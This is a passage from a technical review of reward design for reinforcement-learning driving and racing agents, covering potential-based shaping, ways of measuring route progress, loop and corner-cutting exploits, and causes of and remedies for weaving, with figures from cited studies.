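A driving reward can counter this through the true crash penalty, which the lava task lacked. If Φ runs from −1 to 0, a crash receives at most +1 from shaping, so a penalty well above 1 makes the immediate reward for crashing negative everywhere. If Φ is in metres, a crash at the start of a 1,000-metre route receives +1,000, and a penalty of 100 would do little to deter an untrained agent. This is a strong practical reason to keep the scale of Φ small relative to the crash penalty.

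The clipped-bonus agents had the lowest early death rate on the lava task (7.7%), presumably because they were looping elsewhere. So a low crash rate during training isn't evidence that an agent is learning to reach its goal.

### What a constant shift can and can't repair

Adding 1 to the potential didn't cure the permanent loops that had ruined three shortest-path runs on the wall task. In the runs that learned, the constant changed the rewards as intended, so episodes that timed out now received less shaping reward than episodes that reached the goal. But loops were about as common overall as before.

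The shift also slowed learning. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten shifted runs were still succeeding in fewer than 5% of training episodes, compared with three of the ten unshifted runs. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the loops may have occurred because the agent couldn't predict the shaping reward from such a small view, or because the code automatically rescaled rewards, but they tested neither explanation. Ten runs per condition is a small sample, and the overall difference in learning score between shortest-path shaping and no shaping wasn't statistically significant on this task (p = 0.22).

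*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for choosing a constant to add to the potential. If r is the usual reward per step and Q₀ is the learner's initial estimate, the designer calculates b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r and adds b/(γ − 1) to the potential everywhere except at terminal states. This adds b to the reward for every ordinary step, so a step that leaves the potential unchanged no longer looks good or bad merely because of the initial estimates. Such a constant can have larger side effects in a driving task.

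With a time penalty of 1 per step, initial estimates of zero and γ = 0.99, b is 1 and the constant is −100. Shaping then adds 1 to the reward for every ordinary step, which cancels the time penalty, but adds 100 for a step into any ending, including a crash. The best policy hasn't changed, but an untrained agent has a new reason to crash early. According to the paper, the method is less suitable when episodes are short or when the difference between endings matters. Both conditions are common in driving.

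Adding a constant to Φ can't give every step the right sign on a long route. Suppose Φ is measured in metres, the car moves one metre per step, and γ = 0.99. A forward step earns a positive reward only where Φ is below 99, and a backward step earns a negative one only where Φ is above −99, so a constant can place at most about 198 metres of the route in the range where both signs are right. With γ = 0.999 per step, the range is about ten times as long. Outside it, a forward step still earns more than standing still, and standing still earns more than a backward step, so a wrong sign doesn't by itself make the agent loop.

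### Why the right optimum may go unlearned

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a learning algorithm may still never find it. The theorem of Ng and colleagues compares complete policies by their exact expected returns, while a learning algorithm has only a limited number of drives and an imperfect estimate of what each action leads to. The algorithm improves its current policy in small steps and may settle on one that no small change improves.

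PPO judges an action by comparing what happened over the following steps with the critic's predictions. In these experiments, each later step gets about 6% less weight than the one before, so a step 11 steps ahead counts about half as much as the current one. This short window causes no trouble if the critic predicts the shaping correctly, because the expected shaping cancels out. Otherwise, the agent may respond to the shaping it has already received and miss the later shaping that would offset it.

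Agents can also loop without being rewarded for it, so a looping car doesn't prove that the reward is faulty. Khabibullaev and Dandekar examined five unshaped runs in detail in the lava task with the larger view. When those agents always took their highest-rated action, they never died, but they ran out of time in 38% of episodes, looping in every one of them. The agents had no memory and could see only nearby cells, so an agent that returned to a view it had already seen would choose the same action again.

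### How far the grid results apply to driving

The result for the clipped bonus should carry over well from the grid to the road. The extra reward comes from the same arithmetic in both, and a car can collect it by reversing or going round a block. Training may find that loop less often with a car, because the grid agent could turn on the spot and go back and forth in six actions, while a car needs space, time and a suitable gear.

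Shortest-path distance probably also works better than straight-line distance wherever barriers separate the car from its destination. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a 2026 drone experiment by Zhang and colleagues with a similar result. At 9 m/s, the drone succeeded in none of its flights with a reward based on straight-line distance and in 43.75% with one based on shortest-path distance. Those rewards weren't potential-based, so the result supports using shortest-path distance more than it supports using potential-based shaping.

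The benefit may be smaller for a car that already receives its route. The grid agent struggled because it had to search for an opening it couldn't see. A driving agent that observes the direction of its next waypoint needs to search much less, and its difficulties are more likely to involve traffic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* gives the example of an agent whose lane-keeping and safety rewards lead it to follow a slow vehicle indefinitely. A better distance measure wouldn't necessarily make it overtake.

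The death rates and the three failed runs are the results least likely to transfer to driving. The lava carried no penalty, the agent had no memory, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the same PPO settings for every reward. Driving systems differ on at least some of these points. The failed runs are still a good reason to train several agents with different random seeds, including some without shaping. If only the shaped agents get stuck, the shaping may be the cause even when its formula is correct.

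## Measuring progress along the route

Potential-based shaping and signed progress rewards both depend on measuring how far along its route the car is. A simulator gives the car's position on the map, but the reward code has to convert that into a position on the route. Mistakes in this conversion can bring back loops that the reward formula would otherwise rule out.

The table lists five ways to measure progress. In the formulas, pₜ is the car's position along the route in metres, mₜ is the high-water mark (the furthest position the car has reached so far in the episode), v is speed, θ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the road, and Δt is the duration of a step.

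| Measure | Reward for one step | Reward for repeating a loop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed change in position | pₜ − pₜ₋₁ | 0 | Position can jump where the route meets itself |
| Speed along the road | v cos θ Δt | 0 on a straight road, sometimes positive on a bend | Wrong sign in reverse if v is never negative |
| Waypoints that pay once | A fixed sum at each new waypoint | 0 | Can change which route the car prefers |
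| Distance beyond the high-water mark | max(0, pₜ − mₜ₋₁) | 0 | Depends on a number the agent may not observe |
| Share of route completed | 100 × new metres completed ÷ route length | 0 | Shares any fault in the position measure |

The measures differ most when a car goes back along the route. Suppose a car drives 600 metres up a straight 1,000-metre route, returns to the 400-metre point and stops. The signed changes in position add up to 400, and so does the speed along the road, summed over time. Waypoints worth 100 each, placed every 100 metres, give 600. Measuring the furthest point reached also gives 600, and the share of the route completed is 60 points out of 100 if the code counts the furthest point.

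### Finding the car's position

In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Fuchs, Song and colleagues trained an agent to race in a realistic driving game. A lap time is available only once per lap, so they rewarded course progress instead. At every step, their code finds the point on the track's centreline that corresponds to the car's position, and the reward is how far that point has moved along the centreline since the previous step. They argue that maximising this reward closely approximates minimising the lap time if the discount factor is high enough.

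Bári (2025), in *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments*, derives the same reward in a different way. Racing drivers often have a display that compares their time at each point of the track with a reference lap. If the reference lap follows the centreline at constant speed and every step lasts equally long, the time gained in a step depends only on the distance covered along the centreline.

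The code usually measures progress from the point on the route line nearest the car, and that point can jump. Suppose a route runs 500 metres along one side of a divided road, makes a U-turn and comes back on the other side, 15 metres away. The 100-metre point is then directly across the road from the 900-metre point. A car that drives across the central strip there collects 800 metres' worth of reward after about 8 metres of driving, when the other side of the route becomes the nearer one.

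Under the plain signed formula, an agent can't collect the reward for that jump repeatedly. As long as the measured position depends only on where the car is, driving back across the strip subtracts the same 800 metres. The jump still rewards an illegal short cut, though, and it does more harm when combined with other rules. Under a high-water mark, a single false reading of 900 metres leaves the car with no reward for driving the 800 metres it skipped.

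As with a replanned route, limiting the size of each reward can let the car gain reward by driving in circles. Suppose a route crosses itself, passing the same junction at 200 metres and again at 900. When the car returns to the junction, the nearest point on the route may jump from 900 back to 200. If the code limits every change to 10 metres, the car loses only 10 for the jump and can then earn 700 by driving the same circuit again.

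A common remedy is to search for the nearest route point only within a short distance of the previous one. At 30 metres per second with steps of 0.1 seconds, a car moves 3 metres per step, so a window of 10 metres in each direction is ample and excludes the other branch in both examples, except very near the junction. There, the code can also compare the car's heading with the direction of each branch. If the car leaves the route and rejoins it outside the window, the stored position gets stuck, so the code needs a rule for locating the car on the route again.

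The window also makes the reward depend on the car's history. Two cars at the same junction, one 200 metres along the route and the other 900, can earn different rewards for the same turn. The agent needs an observation that distinguishes the two cases, such as the direction of the next waypoint.

### Crossing the start line

On a circuit, a car's position drops from the full lap length to zero at the start line. If a car 5 metres past the line on a 4,000-metre lap reverses 10 metres, its position becomes 3,995, and subtracting the old position from the new one gives a reward of 3,990. Driving the same 10 metres forward gives −3,990, so the rewards for a complete lap add up to zero and the agent has no reason to race.

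A programmer who notices the penalty for finishing a lap may correct only that case, by adding 4,000 whenever the change is below −2,000. Driving forward over the line then earns the correct 10, but reversing over it still earns 3,990. A car that shuttles across the line therefore gains 4,000 each round trip, as much as for a whole lap.

The correction has to work in both directions. If the change is below −2,000, the code adds 4,000, and if it is above 2,000, the code subtracts 4,000. Reversing 10 metres over the line then reduces the reward by 10. As a second safeguard, Bári's agent receives a penalty and the episode ends when the car turns back or progresses backwards. A bonus for finishing a lap needs similar care, because a car could otherwise reverse over the line and collect the bonus by driving forward again.

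### Speed along the road

Multiplying speed by cos θ avoids the jumps in position, and the cosine averages zero over a full circle at steady speed. *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* (2021) compares a reward for changes in position with an established alternative that rewards velocity along a reference line and penalises sideways distance from it.

The speed v should be negative when the car reverses, but many simulators report it as a number that is never negative. A car that faces up the road and reverses down it has cos θ = 1, so it earns a positive reward in both directions and can collect reward by driving back and forth. The reward should depend on the direction in which the car moves, whichever way it faces. *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable formula, vₓ cos ψ + v_y sin ψ, where vₓ and v_y are the components of the car's velocity on the map and ψ is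 the road's direction at the nearest point. *PlanRL* uses the formula to plan the car's path and not as a reward, but its value is negative when the car moves back down the road, as a reward's should be.

Bends cause a smaller error. A car that drives forward round a right-angle bend in the outer lane and returns in the inner lane travels farther forward than back. With lanes 3.5 metres apart, the difference is about 5.5 metres, and a reward of v cos θ counts it as progress on every loop. Dividing v cos θ by 1 − d/R removes the error, where R is the radius of the centreline and d is how far the car is inside it. The result is the rate at which the car's position along the centreline changes, so a designer who makes this correction is effectively measuring position again.

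The gain is tiny compared with the gain from circling under a plain speed reward, but it is a good reason not to treat v cos θ as an exact measure of net progress, particularly in a long undiscounted episode or where the two directions of a road are far apart.

### Waypoints that pay once

Rewarding a waypoint only on the first visit removes the incentive to keep recrossing it, but a car may still loop back once to collect a waypoint it missed. Suppose each waypoint gives a reward of 100, the car passes one just outside its trigger radius, and going back takes 20 seconds at a penalty of 1 per second. The car then gains 80 by going back. The designer can prevent this by making the trigger a line across the whole road, or by treating a waypoint as passed once the car has reached a later one.

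If the car has to collect waypoints in order, missing one can block all later rewards. Allowing any order avoids this, but it lets the car collect later waypoints early where the route crosses itself.

A one-time milestone can also change which route the car prefers. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* bases this warning on shaping theory and does not test it separately. Its experiments use small grid worlds and simulated robots, where a typical milestone is picking up a key.

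The same can happen on a road. Suppose a car can reach its destination in 100 seconds through side streets or 130 seconds on a main road. It loses 1 point per second and gets the same arrival bonus on either route, so the side streets score 30 points higher. Adding a 50-point milestone to the main road makes that slower route score 20 points higher, even though the car can collect it only once.

Placing milestones at points that every acceptable route passes through removes this bias, but a milestone can change how much risk the agent accepts. If reaching the halfway milestone earns 50 points and crashing loses 40, driving past the milestone and then crashing scores 10, while staying parked scores 0. A potential-based bonus avoids both problems because it subtracts any added potential by the end of the drive.

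### The high-water mark

A reward for distance beyond the high-water mark works like a continuous row of one-time waypoints. At each step it equals the increase in the mark, mₜ − mₜ₋₁, so the total for an episode can't exceed the length of the route. The clipped progress bonus looks similar in code, but it compares the car's position with its position at the previous step, so it rewards the car again for every metre it regains.

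A drawback of rewarding only new progress is that the reward depends on the past. Suppose two cars are at the 400-metre point. One has never been further, while the other reached 700 metres and came back. Over the next 10 metres, the first earns a reward of 10 and the second earns nothing. If the agent's observations are the same in both cases, it can't tell which reward to expect and can only learn an average. This noise can slow learning, and the best action may also differ between the two cars.

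Adding the distance back to the mark, m − p, to the agent's observations solves this problem. The agent then knows that the second car must drive 300 metres before it earns anything, but it still gets no reward along the way. With a time penalty, the total reward over those 300 metres is negative, so an agent that hasn't yet learned about the reward beyond them may give up. Under a signed measure, the car loses 300 when it falls back and earns 300 as it recovers, so the reward guides the agent at every step.

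With a high-water mark, where the car earns reward only for passing its furthest point so far, it also loses no reward by reversing. This is useful if the car has to back out of a blocked street, but the designer then needs a separate penalty for needless reversing.

### Sharing out a fixed total

The signed measure that Knox and colleagues consider scales progress by the length of the route, so that a completed trip adds up to 1. With the printed sign corrected, the reward for one step is:

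(Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ) / L₀

Here Lₜ is the remaining route length after step t, for example along the shortest legal path, and L₀ is the length at the start.

Dividing progress by route length makes trips of different lengths comparable, but it also changes the weight of progress relative to other reward terms. The agent earns a tenth as much per metre of progress on a 10-kilometre trip as on a 1-kilometre trip. A fixed penalty per metre of rough driving therefore counts ten times as heavily against progress on the longer trip.

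Knox and colleagues raise a more basic objection. One policy might always stop exactly halfway, while another completes half of its trips and doesn't start the others. Both would average 0.5, because each metre adds the same amount to the score wherever it lies on the route. Knox and colleagues would prefer a ride service that cancels half the time to one that always drops them off halfway, and most passengers would probably agree. The objection applies equally to progress in metres.

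An arrival bonus B breaks the tie. The policy that stops halfway still averages 0.5, while the one that completes half of its trips averages 0.5(1 + B). Rewarding changes in the square of the share of the route completed also breaks the tie. Stopping halfway then earns 0.25, while completing half of all trips still averages 0.5. Loops still earn nothing in total.

Neither option captures everything a passenger cares about. Knox and colleagues suspect that a drop-off is generally worst when it is far from both the start and the destination. They also note that its value depends on the purpose of the trip, since someone going to a drug store may need urgent medicine or only a snack. A curve that fits their suspicion would fall below zero in the middle of the route. One example is 3x² − 2x, where x is the share of the route completed, but it penalises the whole first third of the trip, so an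 untrained agent might learn to stay parked. Potential-based shaping could guide the agent through that third without changing how the reward ranks policies.

### Planners trained on route completion

The system in *CaRL* is the clearest example of a driving planner whose only source of positive reward is the share of the route completed. Jaeger and colleagues define the reward at each step as

RCₜ × (product of penalty factors) − T

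where RCₜ is the percentage of the route completed in that step and T is a penalty for certain endings. Each factor lies between 0 and 1. A car that exceeds the speed limit, drifts from its lane centre or drives uncomfortably earns less for the ground it covers. Collisions, running red lights and straying more than 30 metres from the route end the episode, as does standing almost still for more than 90 seconds.

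The multiplication is safe only if each stretch of road counts once. Suppose a designer copied the formula but let RCₜ become negative when the car lost ground. The car could drive 100 metres up its own side of the road, turn round and return on the opposite side, where the penalty factor is zero. The return trip would subtract nothing from the reward, and the car could then be rewarded for the same 100 metres again. Jaeger and colleagues rule this out in principle by stating that there are only 100 points to collect, but a designer who borrows the formula should check that the completion counter never credits the same stretch twice.

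They compared this reward with Roach's, which adds up terms for desired speed, position and heading. In CARLA, they trained each version on about 10 million samples, with five training runs each. The scores below are driving scores, which are route completion multiplied by penalties for infractions.

| Reward | Updates from batches of 256 samples | Updates from batches of 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
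| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

The simple route-completion reward did worse with small batches and much better with large ones. With Roach's reward, agents trained on large batches stayed put on many routes, because a stationary car still received a high reward for its position and heading. With about 10 million samples, the route-completion agent's best score was slightly higher than Roach's (38 against 34), but it needed the larger batches. With 300 million samples, it reached 64, compared with 22 for Roach trained with its original settings and 73 for a hand-written planner with extra information about the test scenarios. This is good evidence that route completion is enough to learn from at scale.

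The reward also penalizes crashes only lightly. T is 1 for a collision, so crashing halfway scores about 49 and staying parked scores 0, which fails Knox and colleagues' comparison of those two outcomes. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that an untrained agent would not learn to avoid driving. The main deterrent is losing the points for the rest of the route, and fewer of those remain as the car nears its destination. A crash lowers the final score by about 51 points at the halfway mark but only about 6 when the car is 95% of the way along the route.

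In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) used almost the same reward to fine-tune a camera-based planner that had first learned to imitate expert drives. On the long CARLA routes that Jaeger and colleagues also used, fine-tuning raised average route completion from 20% to 42%, and the share of routes completed without failure from zero to 25%. On a benchmark with much shorter routes, the driving score rose only from 85.1 to 85.9. These comparisons measure the combined effect of the reward and the extra training.

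Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (2026) trains a planner called DriveRL with a one-time bonus for reaching a goal, penalties for serious failures, and a small reward at every step for driving well. The step reward is the product of six quality scores divided by 110, the number of steps in an episode, so it adds up to at most 1 over an episode.

In DriveRL, the episode continues after the car arrives. The car can then keep earning the quality reward, so the arrival bonus doesn't have to outweigh the future rewards from driving in a loop. The goals in training come from positions that human drivers reached shortly afterwards in recorded traffic, which probably explains why the car earns the single bonus often enough to learn from it. In nuPlan, a simulator built from real driving logs, DriveRL averaged 93.0 out of 100 across three sets of scenarios and scored higher than the replayed human drives on all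 three.

Not every recent system has moved to rewards of this kind. Lim and colleagues still use a sum of speed, position and heading terms based on Roach, and they report that their agent scores higher in CARLA than earlier agents that controlled the steering and pedals directly. When the desired speed is 6 metres per second, a car travelling at a lower speed v receives a speed reward of v/6, so this term rewards distance driven.

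Other parts of that system prevent circling. The heading penalty averages about 1.57 per step over a full circle, which exceeds the maximum speed reward of 1, and the episode ends if the car strays 3.5 metres from the route's centreline. A designer who copies only the speed term would lose this protection.

### Cutting corners and driving too fast

A measure that does not reward driving in loops can still reward other bad driving. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a car makes more progress along the centreline by driving further inside on corners. On a bend with a centreline radius of 20 metres, a car 4 metres inside the line gains 1.25 metres of progress for every metre it drives. A racing team wants this incentive as long as the car stays on the track, but on a public road it could put the car on the wrong side.

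*A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) adds a penalty for short cuts. At each step, it multiplies the car's speed by the time that at least three tyres were outside the track limits, so the penalty is proportional to the distance driven off the track. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025) keeps both the progress reward and this penalty for races against other cars.

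Whether such a penalty works depends on its weight. Suppose 30 metres of grass separate the two sides of a 200-metre hairpin. Crossing the grass saves 170 metres of driving, which gives the car time to earn 170 metres' worth of reward further round the circuit. If the car is equally fast on grass, the penalty per metre of grass has to exceed 170/30, or about 5.7, times the progress reward per metre. A weight chosen for gentle corners may be far too low for a hairpin.

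Fuchs and colleagues found that without a penalty for touching walls, their agents didn't brake for sharp curves and ground along the walls instead. They attribute the lack of braking to discounting, which gives more weight to progress now than to progress later. A fixed penalty either had no effect or led the agents to brake fully and stand still, depending on its size. A penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed worked, and the trained agents beat the fastest human lap in all three test settings, by 0.04 to 0.62 seconds.

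Discounting has the same effect on an ordinary trip. With a reward of 1 per metre and γ = 0.99 per second, a 1,000-metre route returns about 634 at 10 metres per second and about 732 at 15. If crashing has no separate penalty, the faster drive has the higher expected return even with up to a 13% risk of crashing at the start. Without discounting, both drives return 1,000 if completed, so the progress reward doesn't favour the faster one.

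Penalty factors can limit speeding and corner cutting directly. In *CaRL*, the speed factor falls steadily from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. At a limit of 50 km/h, driving at 54 km/h makes the car 8% faster but halves its reward for each metre. The factor for leaving the lane centre is meant to limit corner cutting. Jaeger and colleagues report that without it, the agent still learned to drive but ignored the lanes and used the whole drivable surface.

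Jaeger and colleagues met a further problem in nuPlan, where every episode lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. The agents drove aggressively for quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions, since a car that had finished its route had no more reward to lose. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a constant reward for every step the car survives, which accounts for 60 of the 100 available points. This doesn't encourage circling because the car can't make the episode longer. In a task that ends on arrival, the same bonus would give the car 4 points for every extra second it spent on the road, so it could again earn more by circling.

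## Weaving that route progress does not remove

A car that weaves down a straight road still gets closer to its destination. Signed progress, one-time waypoints and potential-based shaping all stop a car from gaining reward by driving in loops, but weaving reduces the reward from these methods so little that an agent may never learn to drive straight.

### What a weave costs

Suppose the car swings A metres to each side of the middle of its lane, following a sine wave that repeats every L metres of road. At distance x along the road, its path has a slope of (2πA/L) cos(2πx/L) relative to the road. Where the slope is s, and s is small, covering a metre of road takes about 1 + s²/2 metres of driving. The squared cosine averages one half, so the average is

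extra path per metre of road ≈ ½ × ½ × (2πA/L)² = (πA/L)²

With A = 0.5 metres and L = 20 metres, that is about 0.6%. Tripling A to 1.5 metres multiplies it by nine, to about 5.6%.

The table applies this to a 1,000-metre route with a reward of 1 per metre of progress and γ = 0.99 per second. Both weaves repeat every 20 metres, and the returns are calculated for a steady 5 m/s.

| Swing to each side | Extra path | Discounted return | Peak sideways acceleration at 5 m/s | Peak sideways acceleration at 10 m/s |
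|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 433 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0.6% | 431 | 1.2 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 5.6% | 417 | 3.7 m/s² | 14.8 m/s² |

The smaller weave lowers the return by about 0.4%. A difference of half a percentage point in the risk of crashing at the start would outweigh that. Without discounting, all three cars collect 1,000 if they arrive, so weaving does not lower the return.

A passenger would object much sooner, because at 10 m/s the smaller weave accelerates them sideways at more than the 4 m/s² used earlier for a hard corner, and the direction reverses every second. The larger weave would need more grip at that speed than ordinary road tyres have.

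A reward for speed alone does not penalise weaving, as the first section showed, and recent racing rewards still include speed terms. *RLPP* (2025), which trains an agent for one-tenth-scale cars, adds normalised speed to normalised progress. If the two terms have equal weight, the larger weave lowers the reward per second by about 2.6%, half the reduction under progress alone.

### Weaving in small-scale racing

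Much of the evidence comes from F1TENTH (now also called RoboRacer), a competition for one-tenth-scale racing cars. In *TC-Driver*, Ghignone, Baumann and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in the F1TENTH simulator with a reward for progress along the track and a small penalty for leaving the track limits. The agent swerved on straights where the best line was almost straight. Over a lap of about 470 metres, it drove 12.67 metres farther than a conventional controller that planned with an exact model of the car.

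That is an excess of about 2.8%. By the formula above, a steady weave of half a metre to each side every 9 or 10 metres would account for all of it. Some of the excess probably came from wider lines through corners, so the actual weave may have been smaller.

In *Latent Imagination Facilitates Zero-Shot Transfer in Autonomous Racing*, Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues (2021) also used a progress reward for an F1TENTH car. Their agent's steering resembled an on-off switch and produced "unnecessarily curvy trajectories".

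Agents can weave without a speed incentive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Local Path Following* (2024), a student racing car kept to a constant 4 m/s and the agent chose only the steering. The agent still zigzagged, with a mean steering acceleration of 57.3 degrees per second squared, compared with 4.4 for the expert driver. Another agent, trained on the expert's demonstrations, zigzagged less, but its steering was almost as rough (54.7). Checking only the path can therefore miss rough steering.

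### Four causes and how to tell them apart

Progress hardly changes when a car points slightly away from the road's direction. At 5 degrees off, the car loses only 0.4% of its progress, so the reward gives the agent very little incentive to straighten up. Weaving from any other cause can therefore persist through training.

**Jumps between extreme actions.** *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) uses control theory to explain why agents often choose the largest possible action in one direction or the other. Let a be the steering, from −1 for full left to +1 for full right, and suppose a small change in steering changes the value by s times that amount. If the reward doesn't penalise steering, the agent maximises s × a, so it steers full right whenever s is positive and full left whenever s is negative, however close s is to zero.

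A penalty of a² makes the best steering value a = s/2, within the limits, so a small need for correction produces a small correction. A penalty of |a| gives no steering while s is between −1 and 1 and full steering outside that range, so the steering can still jump.

Seyde and colleagues also tested policies that could choose only the two extremes. On most of their simulated robot tasks, these did about as well as the usual policies. The tasks didn't include driving, but the argument applies to a car on a straight road. If the car's policy favours the extremes, the car can hold its course only by alternating between steering left and right.

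**Delay.** Suppose a car corrects heading errors at a rate of k per second but acts on a heading that is τ seconds old. A standard result for delayed feedback is that the error dies away smoothly if kτ is below about 0.37. Between 0.37 and 1.57 the car swings from side to side but settles, and above 1.57 the swings grow. With k = 3, a delay of 0.1 seconds causes no swings, 0.2 seconds causes swings that fade, and 0.6 seconds causes swings that grow. The limits are usually tighter for a real car, which also has to correct its position in the lane.

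The same steering angle turns a faster car more quickly, so k rises with speed and slowing down helps reduce weaving. When Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues moved their agent from simulation to a real car, network latency delayed the steering, so they had to cut the top speed from 2 to 1.5 m/s (*Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, 2025).

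*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2026) argues that racing controllers often fail abruptly as delay grows, and that the longest delays can matter more than the average. The paper offers a framework and no new experiments, but the thresholds above give some support for the claim about abrupt failure.

**Exploration noise.** During training, many algorithms pick each steering command at random around the value the policy outputs, so a car can weave even if its policy would steer straight. This noise matters more when the training is done on a physical car, as in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026). Other researchers have extended the learning algorithm which that paper builds on with state-dependent exploration, in which the noise varies with the car's situation instead of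 jumping independently at every step.

Each cause has a fairly cheap test:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward indifferent to steering | Score a straight drive and an otherwise identical weaving one | The returns differ by less than about 1% |
| Jumps between extreme actions | Plot the steering commands on a straight road with exploration noise off | Most commands lie near the left and right limits |
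| Delay | Change the delay in the simulator in steps of 0.05 seconds | The swings grow and lengthen with more delay, and shrink at lower speed |
| Exploration noise | Always use the policy's preferred action | The weaving stops |

The exploration test should come before the others because it takes minutes and their results are easier to interpret without exploration noise. Many rewards will fail the first test described even though their agents drive straight, so failing it shows only that the reward permits weaving. Retraining with a small steering penalty shows whether this affects the agent's driving.

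Sensor noise can cause weaving that looks like the weaving caused by delay. The agent in *End-to-end Lidar-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2023) steered steadily in simulation but sometimes oscillated slightly on a real F1TENTH car. The paper attributes this to a difference in sensor noise. A designer can test that explanation by adding realistic noise to the simulator without changing the delay.

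### Penalties in the reward

AWS publishes a sample reward to "prevent zig-zag" for DeepRacer, its model car for teaching reinforcement learning. The reward is higher the closer the car is to the centreline, and it is multiplied by 0.8 whenever the steering angle exceeds 15 degrees in either direction. This factor penalises large steering angles, but weaving consists of repeated changes in steering. A car that alternates between 14 degrees left and 14 degrees right loses nothing through this factor, while one that holds 16 degrees through a tight bend loses a fifth of its reward. AWS gives no measurements of how well this reward works.

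A penalty on the change in steering between steps fits the problem better. *Autonomous overtaking trajectory optimization using reinforcement learning and opponent pose estimation* (2026) includes one among seven reward terms for an F1TENTH car. If the penalty is proportional to the change, the total is the same whether the wheels turn 10 degrees in one step or in ten equal steps. Squaring the change penalizes the sudden turn more, with a total of 100 compared with 10 for the gradual turn.

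The strength of a squared penalty on steering changes also depends on the length of the time step. Halving the time step halves each change and doubles the number of changes, so the total penalty for the same steering movement is half as large.

Steiner and colleagues observed that steering changes above 0.3 radians per second caused unstable driving and frequent crashes, especially on the real car. They therefore multiply the progress reward by factors that reduce it by up to 30% as steering changes pass that threshold, and by up to 70% as the car gets too close to an obstacle. Because the steering factor only reduces the reward for progress, it gives the car no incentive to stand still.

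They print one expression for both factors, and it falls as its input rises. That is right for the distance to an obstacle, but the sign is wrong for steering. With their settings, anyone copying the formula would give perfectly steady steering 99% of the maximum steering penalty. Their description makes clear that they intended the opposite.

*Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024) instead penalises only steering rates above the highest that human drivers used in its demonstrations. The agent can then react as quickly as those drivers did, but it can also weave slowly without penalty. In a car with axles 2.7 metres apart, the half-metre weave at 5 m/s requires the front wheels to turn at no more than 12 degrees per second, which a person can easily do.

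Designers can also penalise distance from a reference path. Ghignone and colleagues trained a second version of their agent that observed a planned path and lost reward for straying from it. Its excess distance was 2.3 metres, compared with 12.67 metres for the first agent. On three new tracks, it was as fast as the first agent on one and faster on the other two, though it crashed more often on one of the two where it was faster. The agents differed in both observations and reward, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

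The printed formula also penalises leaving the track limits too lightly, by only 0.01 per step. By comparison, a car at top speed earns 0.1 per step for progress, and straying 0.2 metres from the path reduces that to −0.1. A designer who borrows the formula needs a much larger penalty for leaving the track, or a rule that ends the episode when the car does so.

Reference paths can also speed up learning. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024) compared three rewards over 50,000 training steps. On average, agents completed about 50% of a lap with a plain progress reward and about 90% with a trajectory-aided reward. Because training was so short, these results are weak evidence of how the progress agents would have driven with more training.

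### Smoothing the policy during training

A penalty in the reward can make learning harder because the agent must work out whether a low reward came from its position or its steering. In *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality*, which used 1:43-scale cars, Chisari, Liniger and colleagues (2020) penalized the policy's output in each policy update instead of in the reward. The output was the rate of change of the steering and motor power, so holding a constant steering angle was not penalized.

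They compared this with a penalty in the reward and a penalty on the neural network's weights. Steering roughness in the table is the root mean square of steering acceleration, in tens of radians per second squared.

| Method | Simulated lap | Simulated steering roughness | Real lap | Real time outside limits, per lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 10.0 s | 14.8 | 13.53 s | 2.15 s |
| Penalty in the reward | 11.3 s | 12.6 | – | – |
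| Penalty on network weights | 9.8 s | 9.7 | 13.18 s | 1.79 s |
| Penalty on policy output | 9.8 s | 10.5 | 11.43 s | 1.07 s |
| Conventional controller | 8.7 s | 4.9 | 10.57 s | 1.53 s |

The reward penalty slowed the simulated lap by 13%, and Chisari and colleagues left that agent out of the real-world results because it performed badly. The output penalty did not slow the simulated lap and made the real car's lap 2.1 seconds faster. The weight penalty made steering slightly smoother but improved performance on the real track much less. Smoother motor commands may explain the difference, since the output penalty reduced their roughness by two thirds and the weight penalty by less than a fifth.

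Brunnbauer and colleagues also added smoothing to the policy's training objective, penalizing both the size of an action and its change since the previous step. This made the steering smoother but did not improve the car's performance.

The CATS method penalises the difference between the policy's actions in successive states and increases the penalty steadily from zero during training. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five simulated control tasks, none of them driving on a road. CATS reduced the paper's measure of oscillation by 63.2% on average, and average returns on the three walking and hopping tasks were no lower than without smoothing. Training took about 20% longer.

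The gradual increase matters because an agent has to discover good behavior before smoothing restricts what it tries. With one of the two learning algorithms, a simulated four-legged robot had an average return of 3,656 without smoothing, 4,251 with CATS, and 2,572 with the full penalty applied from the start. Seyde and colleagues also found that action penalties can hinder exploration. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier reports that penalties in the reward can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse, as they would be for a driving agent rewarded only on arrival.

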